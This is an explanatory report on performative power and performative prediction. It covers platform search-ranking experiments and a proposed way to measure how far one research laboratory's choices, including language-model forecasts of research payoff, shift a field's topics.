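# Performative power in research: measuring how far one laboratory's choices move a field

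## How a forecast of research payoff can change what pays off

Performative power measures how much a population changes when one actor chooses differently. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as a way to study digital platforms, where the actor is a firm and the choice is a change to its algorithm. The measure also makes sense for science, where the population is the researchers in a field, the actor is a laboratory big enough for others to watch, and what changes is the work people do. The measure grew out of machine learning research on predictions that alter what they predict.

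In an invented example, a large robotics laboratory has to choose whether a robot should learn to handle objects by copying human demonstrations or by practising in simulation. Its staff review ten years of results, forecast that simulation will be more productive, and assign forty people to it. They release their simulator. Students elsewhere adopt it, partly because it is free and partly because reviewers now know the work, and a few smaller groups drop their demonstration projects. Three years later, simulation accounts for most of the papers and citations and has the best benchmark scores. The laboratory bases its next forecast on this longer record, which makes the case for simulation look stronger than before.

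Simulation may really have been the better approach, or demonstrations might have done just as well with the same forty people and a free toolkit. Nobody can tell from the record, because demonstrations didn't get that support during those three years.

*Performativity* is the effect of a prediction, or of a predictive model, on the thing it predicts. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, gives the classic illustration, a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and within two days the withdrawals have broken the bank. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a navigation service tells drivers that a road is clear and they all take it, causing a jam. Merton saw that self-fulfilling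 predictions are hard to catch because whoever made one can cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives a test that carries over to laboratories. A belief helped to cause an outcome if changing the belief, with everything else the same, would have changed the outcome. Otherwise, the belief only reflected how things were. When a pupil does well in an exam, as the teacher expected, the teacher may have judged the pupil's talent correctly or taught that pupil better. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by telling teachers that some randomly chosen pupils show special promise. A similar experiment would be hard to run on a large laboratory, which is unlikely to choose its research agenda at random.

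### Predictors and the data they bring about

Ordinary supervised learning trains a model to make small errors on data from a source that is assumed to be fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and adds a *distribution map*, D. For a predictor with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, D(θ) is the distribution of data that people will observe once that predictor is in use. In the robotics case, D(θ) would describe the projects and outcomes that the field would produce if the laboratory forecast with θ. If forecasts have no effect, D(θ) is the same for every θ and the problem is ordinary supervised learning again.

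It then makes sense to score a predictor on the data it brings about. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, the penalty that predictor θ incurs on a single data point z. Perdomo and colleagues define the *performative risk* as

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ).

The difficulty is that θ appears twice, so changing the predictor changes both its answers and the data used to test them. Usually nobody knows D in advance, either. The laboratory sees only the record that followed its actual forecast, not those that would have followed other forecasts.

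What people do in practice is *retraining*. They put a predictor into use, wait, collect the new data, refit, and do it all again:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ).

A predictor is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it already fits the data it helped to produce. It is *performatively optimal* if no other predictor has a lower performative risk. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is easy to check by refitting the predictor on current data and seeing whether it changes. Checking optimality would require knowing how each rival predictor would have performed on the data its own use would have helped to produce.

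Economists once doubted that a forecast could stay accurate after it was published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the doubt to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would upset the conditions it rested on. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be accurate. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, then at least one forecast comes true after publication. The outcome is at or above a forecast of 0 and at or below a forecast of 1, so the forecast and the outcome must be equal somewhere in that range. The machine-learning counterpart of such a forecast is a stable predictor.

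### A stable predictor that is not the best one

A small example shows how stable and optimal predictors can differ. It adapts the biased coin example of Perdomo and colleagues, with research projects in place of coin flips and numbers chosen for convenience.

Half of a field's projects go in direction A and half in direction B. The predictor gives each A project a success chance of 0.5 + θ and each B project 0.5 − θ, so θ measures how strongly the forecast favors A. When θ is 0, A projects succeed 70% of the time and B projects 30%. Raising θ moves good people and money from B to A, so A's true success rate becomes 0.7 + 0.2θ and B's becomes 0.3 − 0.2θ.

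The laboratory fits its first predictor to the old record and gets θ = 0.2, which forecasts a 70% chance of success for A. With that forecast in use, A succeeds 74% of the time. Refitting gives 0.24, then 0.248, and the values approach 0.25, where A succeeds 75% of the time, as forecast. Each refit replaces θ with μ + εθ, where μ is A's built-in advantage and ε is the strength of the field's response (both 0.2 here). The stable predictor is μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25, and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333.

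| Predictor | θ | Forecast for A | A's true success rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old record | 0.200 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Performatively stable | 0.250 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The optimal predictor overstates A's chances by more than six points and still has the lowest error. Its exaggeration draws more talent to A, which makes A's projects safer and B's riskier, and lopsided odds are easier to forecast than even ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, which means lowering error by changing the population instead of predicting it better. Retraining does not find the steering solution because, on the data at the stable point, the 83% forecast has an error of 0.1944 and looks like a mistake. Its error falls only after the field has responded to it. This is why they compare stable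 points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that contradicts what they already believe.

The field as a whole gains nothing in this example. Half of all projects succeed under each of the three predictors, because every success A gains is one that B loses. A drop in a forecaster's error is therefore poor evidence that its forecasts are helping research.

The distribution map is simplified so that the same predictor always produces the same data, whatever came before it. This simplification matters more for science than for coins, because a field that has closed its demonstration laboratories may not reopen them when the forecast changes back.

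### Payoff predictors in practice

A *payoff predictor* is a person or model that forecasts which research directions will succeed, based on how past research turned out. Examples include a laboratory head deciding whom to hire and an experienced member of a grant panel. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to make these forecasts.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a system to predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. They drew pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, which compare several methods on the same benchmarks and so show which idea did better. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these pairs and added a tool that searches earlier papers. On 1,585 test pairs in which at least one idea dated from after June 2024, the system picked the winner 77% of the time,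 while GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning was close to chance. On a subset of 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 64.4% right, and the majority vote of five specialists got 48.9%. That gap is only seven pairs, so the exact margin is unreliable, but the specialists clearly found the task hard.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. They built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, from 2.1 million preprints posted through 2024, and trained models to judge which paper in each pair had more citations. Their best model was right on 83.1% of 904 pairs from 2025. They then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose research ideas, rewarding it when the judge preferred its proposal to the alternatives. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations miss work whose importance emerges late,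 and that nobody has yet carried out the proposed ideas. If researchers carry them out, the results will become part of the record used to train the next judge.

General-purpose models can now do some of this forecasting without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of these models to predict how much a proposed change would move the score on a machine-learning task. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, but its predictions captured only about half of the variance in the results.

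A forecast can influence citations more easily than benchmark results. Citations depend directly on attention, since a paper in a crowded research direction has more people to cite it. Comparing papers within one field reduces that effect but does not remove it. A forecast does not change which of two existing methods scores higher on a benchmark, but it can change which methods researchers spend months carefully tuning and which never appear in a results table.

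This second route is easy to miss. Wen and colleagues attached the names of ten famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and the system remained accurate, so it does not simply favor famous names. But their check does not test whether a famous laboratory influenced the record itself, including which ideas people developed and how much work they put into them.

### Predicting discoveries or redirecting them

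The philosopher Donal Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2025), asks whether systems that forecast discoveries or recommend research projects only predict where science is going or also redirect it. He argues that they must redirect it if they work as intended, because a recommendation that nobody acts on contributes nothing. He does not consider this a fault in itself, but he worries that nobody knows the direction. Some researchers will follow a forecast, while others will avoid the topic it favours because they hope to face less competition and have a better chance of being first elsewhere. The overall effect depends on how many researchers respond in each way, which he treats as an open empirical question.

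Some evidence suggests that researchers follow public signs of promise. *SciImpact* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Jin and colleagues in which prize-winning topics attracted 37% more new entrants. But prizes reward finished work, and committees may favour topics that were already rising, so the figure is weak evidence of how researchers would respond to a forecast.

Khosrowi's most useful point is that accuracy partly measures performative power once researchers read the forecasts and act on them. He calls such predictions "on-policy". A high score on them is ambiguous, because the system may have judged well or people may have done what it recommended. The 77% and the 83.1% above come from "off-policy" tests, on papers the predictors had not influenced, where success is a sign that a system has picked up something real about how research goes. In the A and B example,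 the best attainable error is 0.21 if the field ignores the forecast. If the field responds, the stable predictor's error is 0.1875, although the laboratory has learned nothing new about A's underlying merits.

He also grants that widespread use of these systems is still speculative. That reservation matters less for a dominant laboratory, because even a private forecast can be performative if the organisation behind it is large enough. The laboratory spends its own budget according to its forecast, and other researchers respond to the resulting papers, tools and job openings, whether or not they ever see the forecast.

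To say how large is "large enough", we need to know how much other people's research would change if the laboratory made a different choice. Performative power, the largest average change that one actor can cause by choosing among its available actions, makes this a quantity one could try to estimate. We also need to know how much influence one laboratory must have before retraining can fail to settle. Retraining settled in the example because each shift was a fifth the size of the one before, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that it settles in general when the data respond weakly enough to the predictor. With a stronger response, the shifts need not shrink, and a laboratory could go on refitting its forecasts to a field that keeps moving because of them.

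## Performative power as defined for digital platforms

A video platform can raise its revenue by predicting more accurately what people will watch. It can also push people towards videos that are easier to predict and to sell advertising against. How far it can push them is what Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, set out to measure. They define a firm's performative power as

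P = the supremum, over actions f in F, of the average over all u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the population, and each member u is a unit. On a video platform, the units could be viewers or the people who make the videos, depending on whose behaviour the investigator is studying. The data point z(u) records something about u under current conditions, such as weekly minutes spent on one genre, and z_f(u) is what the record would be if the firm took action f. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*. Nobody can observe both for the same unit at the same moment, so estimating P is a problem of causal inference. The function dist gives the distance between the two records, and E averages over chance. The action set F contains the choices open to the firm. The *supremum* is the largest value that any action in F produces, or the limit the values approach if no action reaches it.

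An invented platform with four viewers and two alternative rankings shows how the parts of the definition fit together. The entries are minutes per week spent on one genre.

| | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 | Viewer 4 | Average | Average distance from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30 | 60 | 0 | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Ranking A | 50 | 40 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 20 |
| Ranking B | 35 | 65 | 5 | 95 | 50 | 5 |

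P is 20 minutes here, because ranking A moves people the most. An analyst who watched only the average would miss this, since A's gains and losses cancel out. Distances are never negative, so they can't cancel, and the average distance is always at least as large as the change in the average. An ordinary estimate of an average effect therefore gives a lower bound on P.

Because P is a supremum, it measures what a firm could do, so a firm that never changes its ranking may still have a lot of power. The measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on P. A test that finds no effect proves little, since another action in F might have a large one. Adding actions to F can raise P but never lower it, so a figure for P can't be interpreted without knowing which actions F includes. F can also include actions other than changes to an algorithm. For example, *Strategically Deceptive Model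 Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) studies institutions that steer people by disclosing one model while deciding outcomes with another.

### Power without a market definition

Competition authorities usually begin by deciding which products belong to the same market. This is hard for a platform that serves viewers, video makers and advertisers at once and charges viewers nothing. The standard measures depend on that decision or on prices. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. The Lerner index measures how far a firm can raise its price above the cost of producing one more unit, the price under perfect competition. Hardt and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the competitive state would look like for digital platforms.

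"Performative Power" also argues that market share is misleading. Opening an account is usually free and takes a minute, and a dormant account counts as much as a busy one. More importantly, market share measures how many people use a service, not how easily they would go elsewhere. A regulator who overlooks a competitor will also get the market shares wrong. Performative power depends on how people respond, so an experiment on users will reflect that competitor's effect even if the regulator doesn't know the competitor exists.

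But someone still has to choose the population, the action set and the distance, and Hardt and colleagues leave open how to choose them well for a given market. They also separate power from harm, so a new ranking that leads people to better videos counts as much as one that leads them equally far towards worse ones. They see a high P as a reason to investigate further, and think a finding of harm needs separate arguments.

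### Learning and steering

Performative power also limits how much a forecaster can gain by taking its own influence into account. For a predictor φ now in use and a candidate replacement θ, let R(φ, θ) be the average loss of θ on the data that people produce under φ. The performative risk of θ then splits in two:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

A firm *learns* when it lowers R(φ, θ), its error on the data it already has. It *steers* when it lowers the term in brackets by choosing a θ whose use will shift the data to where θ has low error.

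In the earlier example of research directions A and B, replacing the laboratory's stable predictor with the optimal one raises the first part by 0.0069, while steering subtracts 0.0111.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a forecaster with little power cannot gain much this way. Let θ_SL be the predictor that ordinary supervised learning picks from data gathered under some earlier predictor, and let θ_PO be the performatively optimal one. Then

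PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP.

L is the *Lipschitz constant* of the loss, the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit of distance. So ignoring one's own influence raises the loss by at most 4LP.

The proof compares whole populations. By the definition of P, no action moves the population more than P, on average, from where it is now. Any two actions therefore lead to populations at most 2P apart, since one might push people in one direction and the other in the opposite direction. Moving the data by 2P changes the average loss of a fixed predictor by at most 2LP. This gives three steps:

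1. When the firm puts θ_SL to use, its loss is at most 2LP higher than on the old data.
2. On the old data θ_SL does at least as well as θ_PO, because supervised learning picked it for exactly that.
3. The loss of θ_PO on the old data is at most 2LP higher than on the data it brings about itself.

Adding these up gives 4LP. If the old data come from the predictor in use now, each of the two shifts is at most P, and the bound falls to 2LP.

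Suppose the laboratory's current predictor is the stable one, and its action set runs from θ = 0.2, the predictor fitted to the old record, to the optimal θ = 0.333. The distance between two outcomes of a project is 1 if one is a success and the other a failure, and 0 otherwise. Moving to the optimal predictor raises A's success rate by one project in sixty and lowers B's by the same amount. If no other outcomes change, P is 1/60. L is 2/3, the difference between the squared errors after a failure (0.694) and after a success (0.028) under an 83% forecast. The general bound is then 0.044 and the tighter one is 0.022, while ignoring the influence actually raises the average squared error by 0.004.

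The bound is loose here, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that it need not be tight for every loss. A tiny P rules out large gains from steering, but the firm may gain little or nothing even when P is large. The P in the bound also has to cover every predictor the firm might choose and all the data that enter its loss, so an estimate of power over one kind of click, for instance, cannot simply go into the formula.

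Economists make a similar distinction between a *price taker*, who has to accept the market price, and a *price maker*, who can change it. A firm with no performative power can only fit its predictor to the world as it is.

### Where a firm's power comes from

To see what raises or lowers P, Hardt and colleagues use a model called *strategic classification*, in which people change their features to get a favourable decision. Suppose a platform promotes every channel whose score reaches a threshold, and each extra point takes the channel's owner one unit of effort. Promotion is worth 15 units, and the best alternative outlet offers 5 without any extra effort. The surplus, Δγ, is 10, so no owner will put in more than 10 units of effort to reach the threshold.

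This limits the platform's power even if it is a monopoly:

P ≤ 2KΔγ,

where K is the greatest distance an owner can cover per unit of cost. With distance in points, K is 1 and P is at most 20. The factor of 2 is there because an owner may already have moved 10 points from the channel's natural score to satisfy the current rule, and a new rule might draw the channel 10 points the other way. If the alternative outlet improves until it also offers 15 units, the surplus is zero and the platform has no power at all, however many channels it hosts.

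A single threshold uses only part of this potential, because owners of channels well above it have no need to change them and owners of channels far below it do not try. A platform that can *personalize* its rule, setting a separate target for each channel, can ask every owner for the largest change that owner would make. Full personalization therefore gives the highest performative power possible in the model, which is the average of those changes.

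In the same model, steering improves the platform's predictions by making channel owners do extra work. Suppose a channel with a natural score of 50 or more will probably keep its audience and a channel below 50 probably won't, even if its owner raises the score. A platform that learned from unmanipulated scores would set the promotion threshold at 50. Owners of channels between 40 and 50 would then raise their scores to 50, and the platform would promote many channels that lose their audience. A platform that anticipates this sets the threshold at 60, so that only owners whose channels start at 50 or above find it worthwhile to reach it, and the platform promotes only the channels it wants. But every owner between 50 and 60 has to work for a promotion the channel already merited, and for an owner starting at 50, the effort cancels out the entire benefit of being promoted.

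### Two competitors with no power

A second platform now enters, offering an identical service. Each platform earns a fixed sum from promoting a good channel and loses the same sum on a bad one. Channel owners go wherever the threshold for promotion is lower, so both platforms keep lowering it until only half of the channels they promote are good and neither makes a profit. Hardt and colleagues show that at this point both have zero performative power.

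If one platform raises its threshold, all the owners leave for its rival, where the threshold is the same as before, so no channel changes. If the platform lowers its threshold instead, it attracts everyone, including channels that lose it money, and the model excludes loss-making choices from the action set. The result resembles Bertrand competition, where two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until neither earns a profit. It also shows that a large market share doesn't guarantee power. Each platform has half the market, which gives a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 5,000 out of 10,000, but neither can get any channel to change.

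The result depends heavily on its assumptions, and dropping them one at a time shows what each contributes.

**No losses.** If a platform is willing to lose money, it can lower its threshold and channel owners will respond. Suppose promotion is worth 10 points of effort and one platform cuts its threshold by 4. Owners who had met the old threshold can reduce their effort by up to 4 points, and some who had given up will now increase theirs by as much as 10. If 5% of channels are in that second group, a bound that Hardt and colleagues derive for this case limits the platform's power to 4 + 0.05 × 10, or 4.5 points. A firm with a rich backer could therefore have power in a market where it would have none if it had to break even.

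The argument about raising the threshold works only if switching is free, so that every owner leaves. If owners have an audience they cannot take with them, some will stay and do the extra work, and the platform has power over those who stay.

Owners of very good channels don't care which threshold they face, since they pass both without effort. In the model, they join the platform with the lower one. The equilibrium depends on this tie-breaking rule. If indifferent owners split evenly instead, a platform could profit by raising its threshold, because it would keep half of the best channels and shed the bad ones.

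P measures what one platform can do while the other keeps its threshold fixed. If both platforms raised their thresholds together, owners would have no better platform to switch to.

The finding of zero performative power depends on people being able to switch freely to an equally good rival and on firms being unable to afford to buy influence, so having a competitor is not enough to produce it.

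### Many forecasters, apart and together

Hardt and colleagues also analyse a *mixture economy*, where each participant picks one of C firms at random and stays with it. A change by one firm reaches only a fraction 1/C of the population. If a monopolist would have power P, each firm has at most P/C. With two firms, each can therefore have up to half the monopolist's power, whereas neither had any when participants could switch freely.

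When every firm takes its own influence into account, the market is in equilibrium if no firm can do better by changing its predictor alone. Each firm's error is then within LP/C of the best any predictor could achieve on the data the firms produce together. As C grows, this margin shrinks toward zero and the firms end up near a performatively stable predictor. If they collude, their combined power equals a monopolist's, and they choose the performatively optimal predictor instead.

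The A and B example can show how quickly this happens. Suppose A's built-in advantage μ and the field's response ε are both 0.2, as before. If C forecasters each influence an equal share of the field, and each minimises its own error over the whole field, they all settle on θ = μ/(1 − ε(1 + 1/C)).

| Forecasters | Forecast for A | A's true success rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or any number colluding | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |
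| Two, independent | 78.6% | 75.7% | 0.1847 |
| Ten, independent | 75.6% | 75.1% | 0.1869 |
| Very many, independent | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |

The overstatement of A's chances shrinks from more than six points to about three with two forecasters, and to half a point with ten. Each forecast becomes more truthful because no forecaster can move the field enough to benefit from exaggerating, but each forecaster's error rises. The population is no harder to influence than before. Ten forecasters acting together could still move it as far as a single dominant one, and Hardt and colleagues mention shared ownership as one way firms might come to act together.

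Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have the same structure. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) models the market's forecast as a weighted average of the traders' forecasts and lets that average influence the event. When all the traders are small, the market's forecast is close to one that comes true after publication. A trader with a large weight can make it less accurate, and the trader's power sets an upper bound on how far that trader's forecast strays from a plain prediction of the outcome.

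### Estimating power from the position of an item

Testing every action a platform could take is impossible, but testing one well-chosen action is enough to give a lower bound on its performative power. Hardt and colleagues swap two neighbouring items on a page, a method they call *discrete display design*.

A platform scores the items it could show each viewer and puts the highest-scoring item in the top slot. A small change to the scores can swap the top two items for every viewer at once. Let z(u) list viewer u's chances of choosing each item or none, and let dist add up the absolute changes in those chances. Let β be the change the swap causes in the average chance that a viewer picks the item that was originally on top. If the action set includes the swap, then P ≥ β. Because the chances always sum to 1, any chance the original top item loses goes to the other options, which strengthens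 the bound to P ≥ 2β.

Published estimates of β usually describe what happens when one viewer at a time sees items in a different order. Applying them to a change that reaches everyone requires assuming *no interference*, meaning that what one viewer sees does not affect what another does. This assumption is reasonable for people clicking on advertisements in private, but it would be a poor one for science, because researchers in a field read one another's work, hire one another and compete.

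Hardt and colleagues took their first number from a study of advertisements on Google's search pages by the marketing researchers Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Zimmerman (2015) describes the study's unusual data in *Sridhar Narayanan*, an article for Stanford's business school. Four large retailers that had once competed came under one owner but kept advertising separately for a while, so the researchers could see the bids and results of all four. Google ranks advertisements by a score that combines the bid with a measure of quality. Narayanan and Kalyanam compared advertisements that had barely won a higher position with those that had barely missed it. This *regression discontinuity* design comes close to a random experiment because the two groups are otherwise much alike.

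Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, or 48 clicks for every 10,000 times it was shown. Advertisements in the second slot averaged about 233 clicks per 10,000 showings, so the gain is 21%. Hardt and colleagues read this as P ≥ 0.0048 and conclude that the search engine has a substantial ability to shape which advertisements people click. The percentage supports this conclusion better than the raw figure does, since few people click on advertisements in any position.

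Zimmerman also reports that moving an advertisement up from third place to second brought no extra clicks. Testing only that swap would have given a lower bound of about zero for the power of a platform that clearly has some. The causal effects were also much smaller than simple correlations suggested, sometimes only a third or a quarter of the size. Attractive advertisements tend to win high positions, so simple correlations include clicks that the advertisements would have drawn anyway.

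### The search experiment

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment modelled on a European competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison services down its search results while showing its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. A central question in the case was how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page.

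Outsiders cannot change Google's algorithm, so the researchers changed what people saw. They wrote a Chrome extension called Powermeter that hid each results page as it loaded, applied a randomly chosen arrangement and then revealed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice. Anyone who repeated a search or reloaded the page got the same arrangement. The extension moved or hid parts of the page but never added anything. A control group of searches kept the original page. In the others, the extension swapped two of the top three ordinary results, hid the shopping boxes, hid the shopping boxes and advertisements, or hid both and also swapped the top two results.

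Between September 2023 and January 2024, the researchers recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants. They dropped clicks on pages the extension could not read reliably, and all clicks from each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while still conscious of taking part. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

On Google, the top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the researchers swapped the same link into second place, it received 24%, a loss of 19 percentage points, or 44% of its clicks. They also hid boxes and advertisements on some pages and worked backwards from those pages to estimate the effect of adding them.

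| Change to the page | Result affected | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Google: first and second results swapped | First | 44% |
| Google: first and third swapped | First | 63% |
| Google: second and third swapped | Second | 39% |
| Google pages with a shopping box: box added | First | 23% |
| Same pages: box and advertisements added | First | 44% |
| Same pages: box added, first result moved down one place | First | 53% |
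| Same pages: box and advertisements added, first result moved down one place | First | 66% |
| Bing: first and second swapped | First | 53% |

The figures for shopping boxes and Bing are less certain than the others because they are based on less data. Only 3.2% of clicks came from pages with a shopping box, and the Bing row uses only about 600 searches.

Whichever result the extension put on top received the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks alone would have seen its own data support each of these orders, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, because Google's original first choice got more clicks in the top position than its replacements did. Position also had a larger effect in searches with more candidate results. The researchers suspect that the leading results are more alike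 there, so their order has more influence on clicks, but they did not randomise the type of search and don't treat this as a causal finding.

The experiment also needs a no-interference assumption, that a rearranged page does not change how the same person behaves in later searches. This is partly why the researchers kept their changes small. In the Commission's investigation, an earlier experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because larger changes made the results noticeably worse. Small, occasional swaps show how people respond while they still trust the ranking. A search engine that made its results worse every day might lose some of that trust and some of its users.

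The sample is also a weak point. The researchers recruited people they could reach personally or by email, and tens of thousands of clicks from 85 people contain less information than the same number of independent clicks. But the Commission's decision reported a loss of similar size in the United Kingdom for a result that dropped two places, so the main effect is less likely to be peculiar to this group. The percentages are shares of recorded clicks, so they are not comparable with the advertising study's 0.0048 clicks per impression, a rate that also counts impressions without a click.

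Search pages have changed since then. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that about 18% of the Google searches it covered produced an AI Overview, a machine-written summary, and that people who saw one were less likely to click links to other sites. Swapping links may still redirect a similar share of the remaining clicks, but the search engine can now also show a summary that replaces the click, which Powermeter did not test.

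To estimate a platform's power over a business, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues multiply the platform's effect on clicks by the share of the business's traffic affected. Their hypothetical example is a price-comparison site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it is one of the top two results. They use the measured loss of 66% for the first position and assume a loss one-fifth smaller for the second. Applying the smaller loss to both positions gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30% of the site's referrals that Google could redirect. The 80% has some basis, since the Commission found that up to 82% of visits to such services in Europe came through Google, but the 70% is purely illustrative. The 66% also applies only to pages with shopping boxes and advertisements. Replacing it with the 44% loss from a simple swap would give 20%.

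The multiplication also shows why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner insist that neither a large market share nor strong control over its own users is enough by itself to give a platform performative power. A search engine that could redirect every click it handled would still have little power over a site that got only 5% of its visitors from search.

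## Defining the measure for a field of research

Hardt and colleagues leave the investigator to choose a population, a data point, a distance and an action set, and nobody has settled these choices for science. In *Performative Power in Science* (2025), the philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen hopes that others will adapt the platform measure, but he leaves the measuring to future work. The version below is one possible construction, and different choices would give different numbers.

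It needs two topic profiles for each researcher u outside the laboratory. A *topic profile* lists the shares of someone's work that go to each topic. Let p₀(u) be the profile u would have at a chosen later date if the laboratory kept to some default course, and let p_f(u) be the profile u would have if it took action f instead. Then

P = the largest value, over actions f in F, of the average over all outside researchers u of E[TV(p₀(u), p_f(u))].

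TV is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two profiles. Suppose a researcher would have spent 60% of the year on topic A and 40% on topic B, but a release changes this to 30% and 70%. Each share changes by 0.3, so the distance is half of 0.6, or 0.3, which is the fraction of the researcher's work that has changed topic. The distance runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with no topics in common. Hardt and colleagues don't halve the sum when they compare viewers' choices, so their scale runs to 2.

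### One hundred researchers

Suppose 100 researchers outside the laboratory each work full time on one topic, 50 on topic A and 50 on topic B. The laboratory releases a tool for A, and ten researchers switch from B to A. Each of the ten has changed by 1 and the other ninety by 0, so the average change is 0.1.

Now suppose that ten others leave A for B, perhaps because the release made the tools they were building for A pointless. The average change is then 0.2, but the field's totals don't show it because 50 people still work on each topic.

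The change in the totals is only a lower bound on P, as with average viewing time on the video platform, and here that bound is zero. The totals may be enough for a funder who cares only about how much work each topic gets, but they would not be enough for the twenty people who had to learn a new subject.

An average of 0.1 could also come from 100 researchers who each move a tenth of their work. P would be the same if ten of them moved all of their work and the rest moved none, so it helps to report how the change is spread across researchers as well.

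### Whom to count

The population must exclude the laboratory's own staff. In the robotics example, the laboratory assigned 40 people to simulation. If all 40 came from other topics, counting them along with 100 outsiders would give an average change of 40/140, or 0.29, even if no outsider did anything differently.

Papers would make awkward units because the definition compares the same unit under two courses of action, and a paper that exists only because of a release has no counterpart in the world without it. People usually have a counterpart, but newcomers cause a similar problem. A student who would have gone into physics may join the field because the tool looks exciting. One remedy is to list the population before the laboratory acts, include students and people in neighbouring fields, and add "outside the field" to the list of topics. The student's move then counts as a change of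 1. However, a larger population dilutes the result, since ten people who move produce an average change of 0.1 among 100 people but 0.01 among 1,000. Two figures for P are comparable only if their populations were drawn up in the same way.

If the laboratory later hires someone on the list, that person should stay on it. Otherwise the count would leave out the people the laboratory influences most.

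With equal weights, a doctoral student counts as much as the head of a group of thirty. Weighting people by the money they control would make P measure influence over resources, which might suit a funding agency better.

The measure also includes indirect effects. A student may switch tools because a supervisor did, and the supervisor because reviewers had come to expect the new tool. The profile p_f(u) is what u ends up doing once everyone has reacted to everyone else. As a result, three laboratories might each be able to move the same ten researchers, so their powers do not add up to a fixed total as market shares do.

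### What counts as a change of topic

A robot manipulation researcher who switches from demonstrations to simulation has moved by 0 if the list of topics has a single entry for robot manipulation, and by 1 if it has an entry for each approach. Splitting topics can raise the distance but never lower it. If the list is fine enough, every new project counts as a change of topic, and P is a poor measure of direction.

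Profiles also leave out how much a researcher publishes. A researcher who publishes twice as much with the same mix of topics has a distance of zero, even if a free tool made the extra work possible.

Total variation treats every switch alike, so moving from simulated grasping to simulated walking counts as much as moving to marine biology. Hardt and colleagues suggest choosing a distance that fits the concern. Someone worried about the burden on video makers, for instance, could use the work needed to change a video. In science, the distance might be the months it takes to learn the new topic. That would be more informative, but someone would have to estimate the months for every pair of topics. This report uses total variation mainly because it needs no such estimates.

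### Compared with what, and when

A platform's effect can be measured against current conditions because people respond to a new ranking within seconds. A research field takes years to respond to a laboratory's choices, and it also changes for other reasons during that time. Comparing the field with its past would attribute all of those changes to the laboratory, so the baseline has to be the field as it would be at the same later date if the laboratory followed its default course.

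The measure requires choosing a baseline course of action. For a laboratory that has always published, the baseline is probably to keep publishing, while for a secretive laboratory it is probably to keep its work private. Any two actions lead to populations at most 2P apart, so switching to another baseline that the laboratory could choose can at most double or halve P. This limit does not hold if the baseline is a world in which the laboratory never existed, because that isn't among the laboratory's options.

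The measured effect depends on the horizon, partly because the baseline changes over time. Suppose a group of universities would have released a similar tool for A two years after the laboratory did. After eighteen months, ten of the 100 researchers are working on A who otherwise would not be, so the effect is 0.1. After five years, eight of those ten would have been working on A anyway, so the effect is 0.02. The effect would also be small over a very short horizon, because people finish their grants and theses before they switch. A single figure for P therefore needs a date, and a curve over several dates would be better.

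### What the laboratory could do

At least five kinds of action belong in the set, and they reach outsiders by different routes.

- Publishing a result shows others what works. It can draw people in, and it can drive away those who were about to publish the same thing.
- Releasing a tool or a model makes work on a topic cheaper, whether or not anyone believes the laboratory's claims about it.
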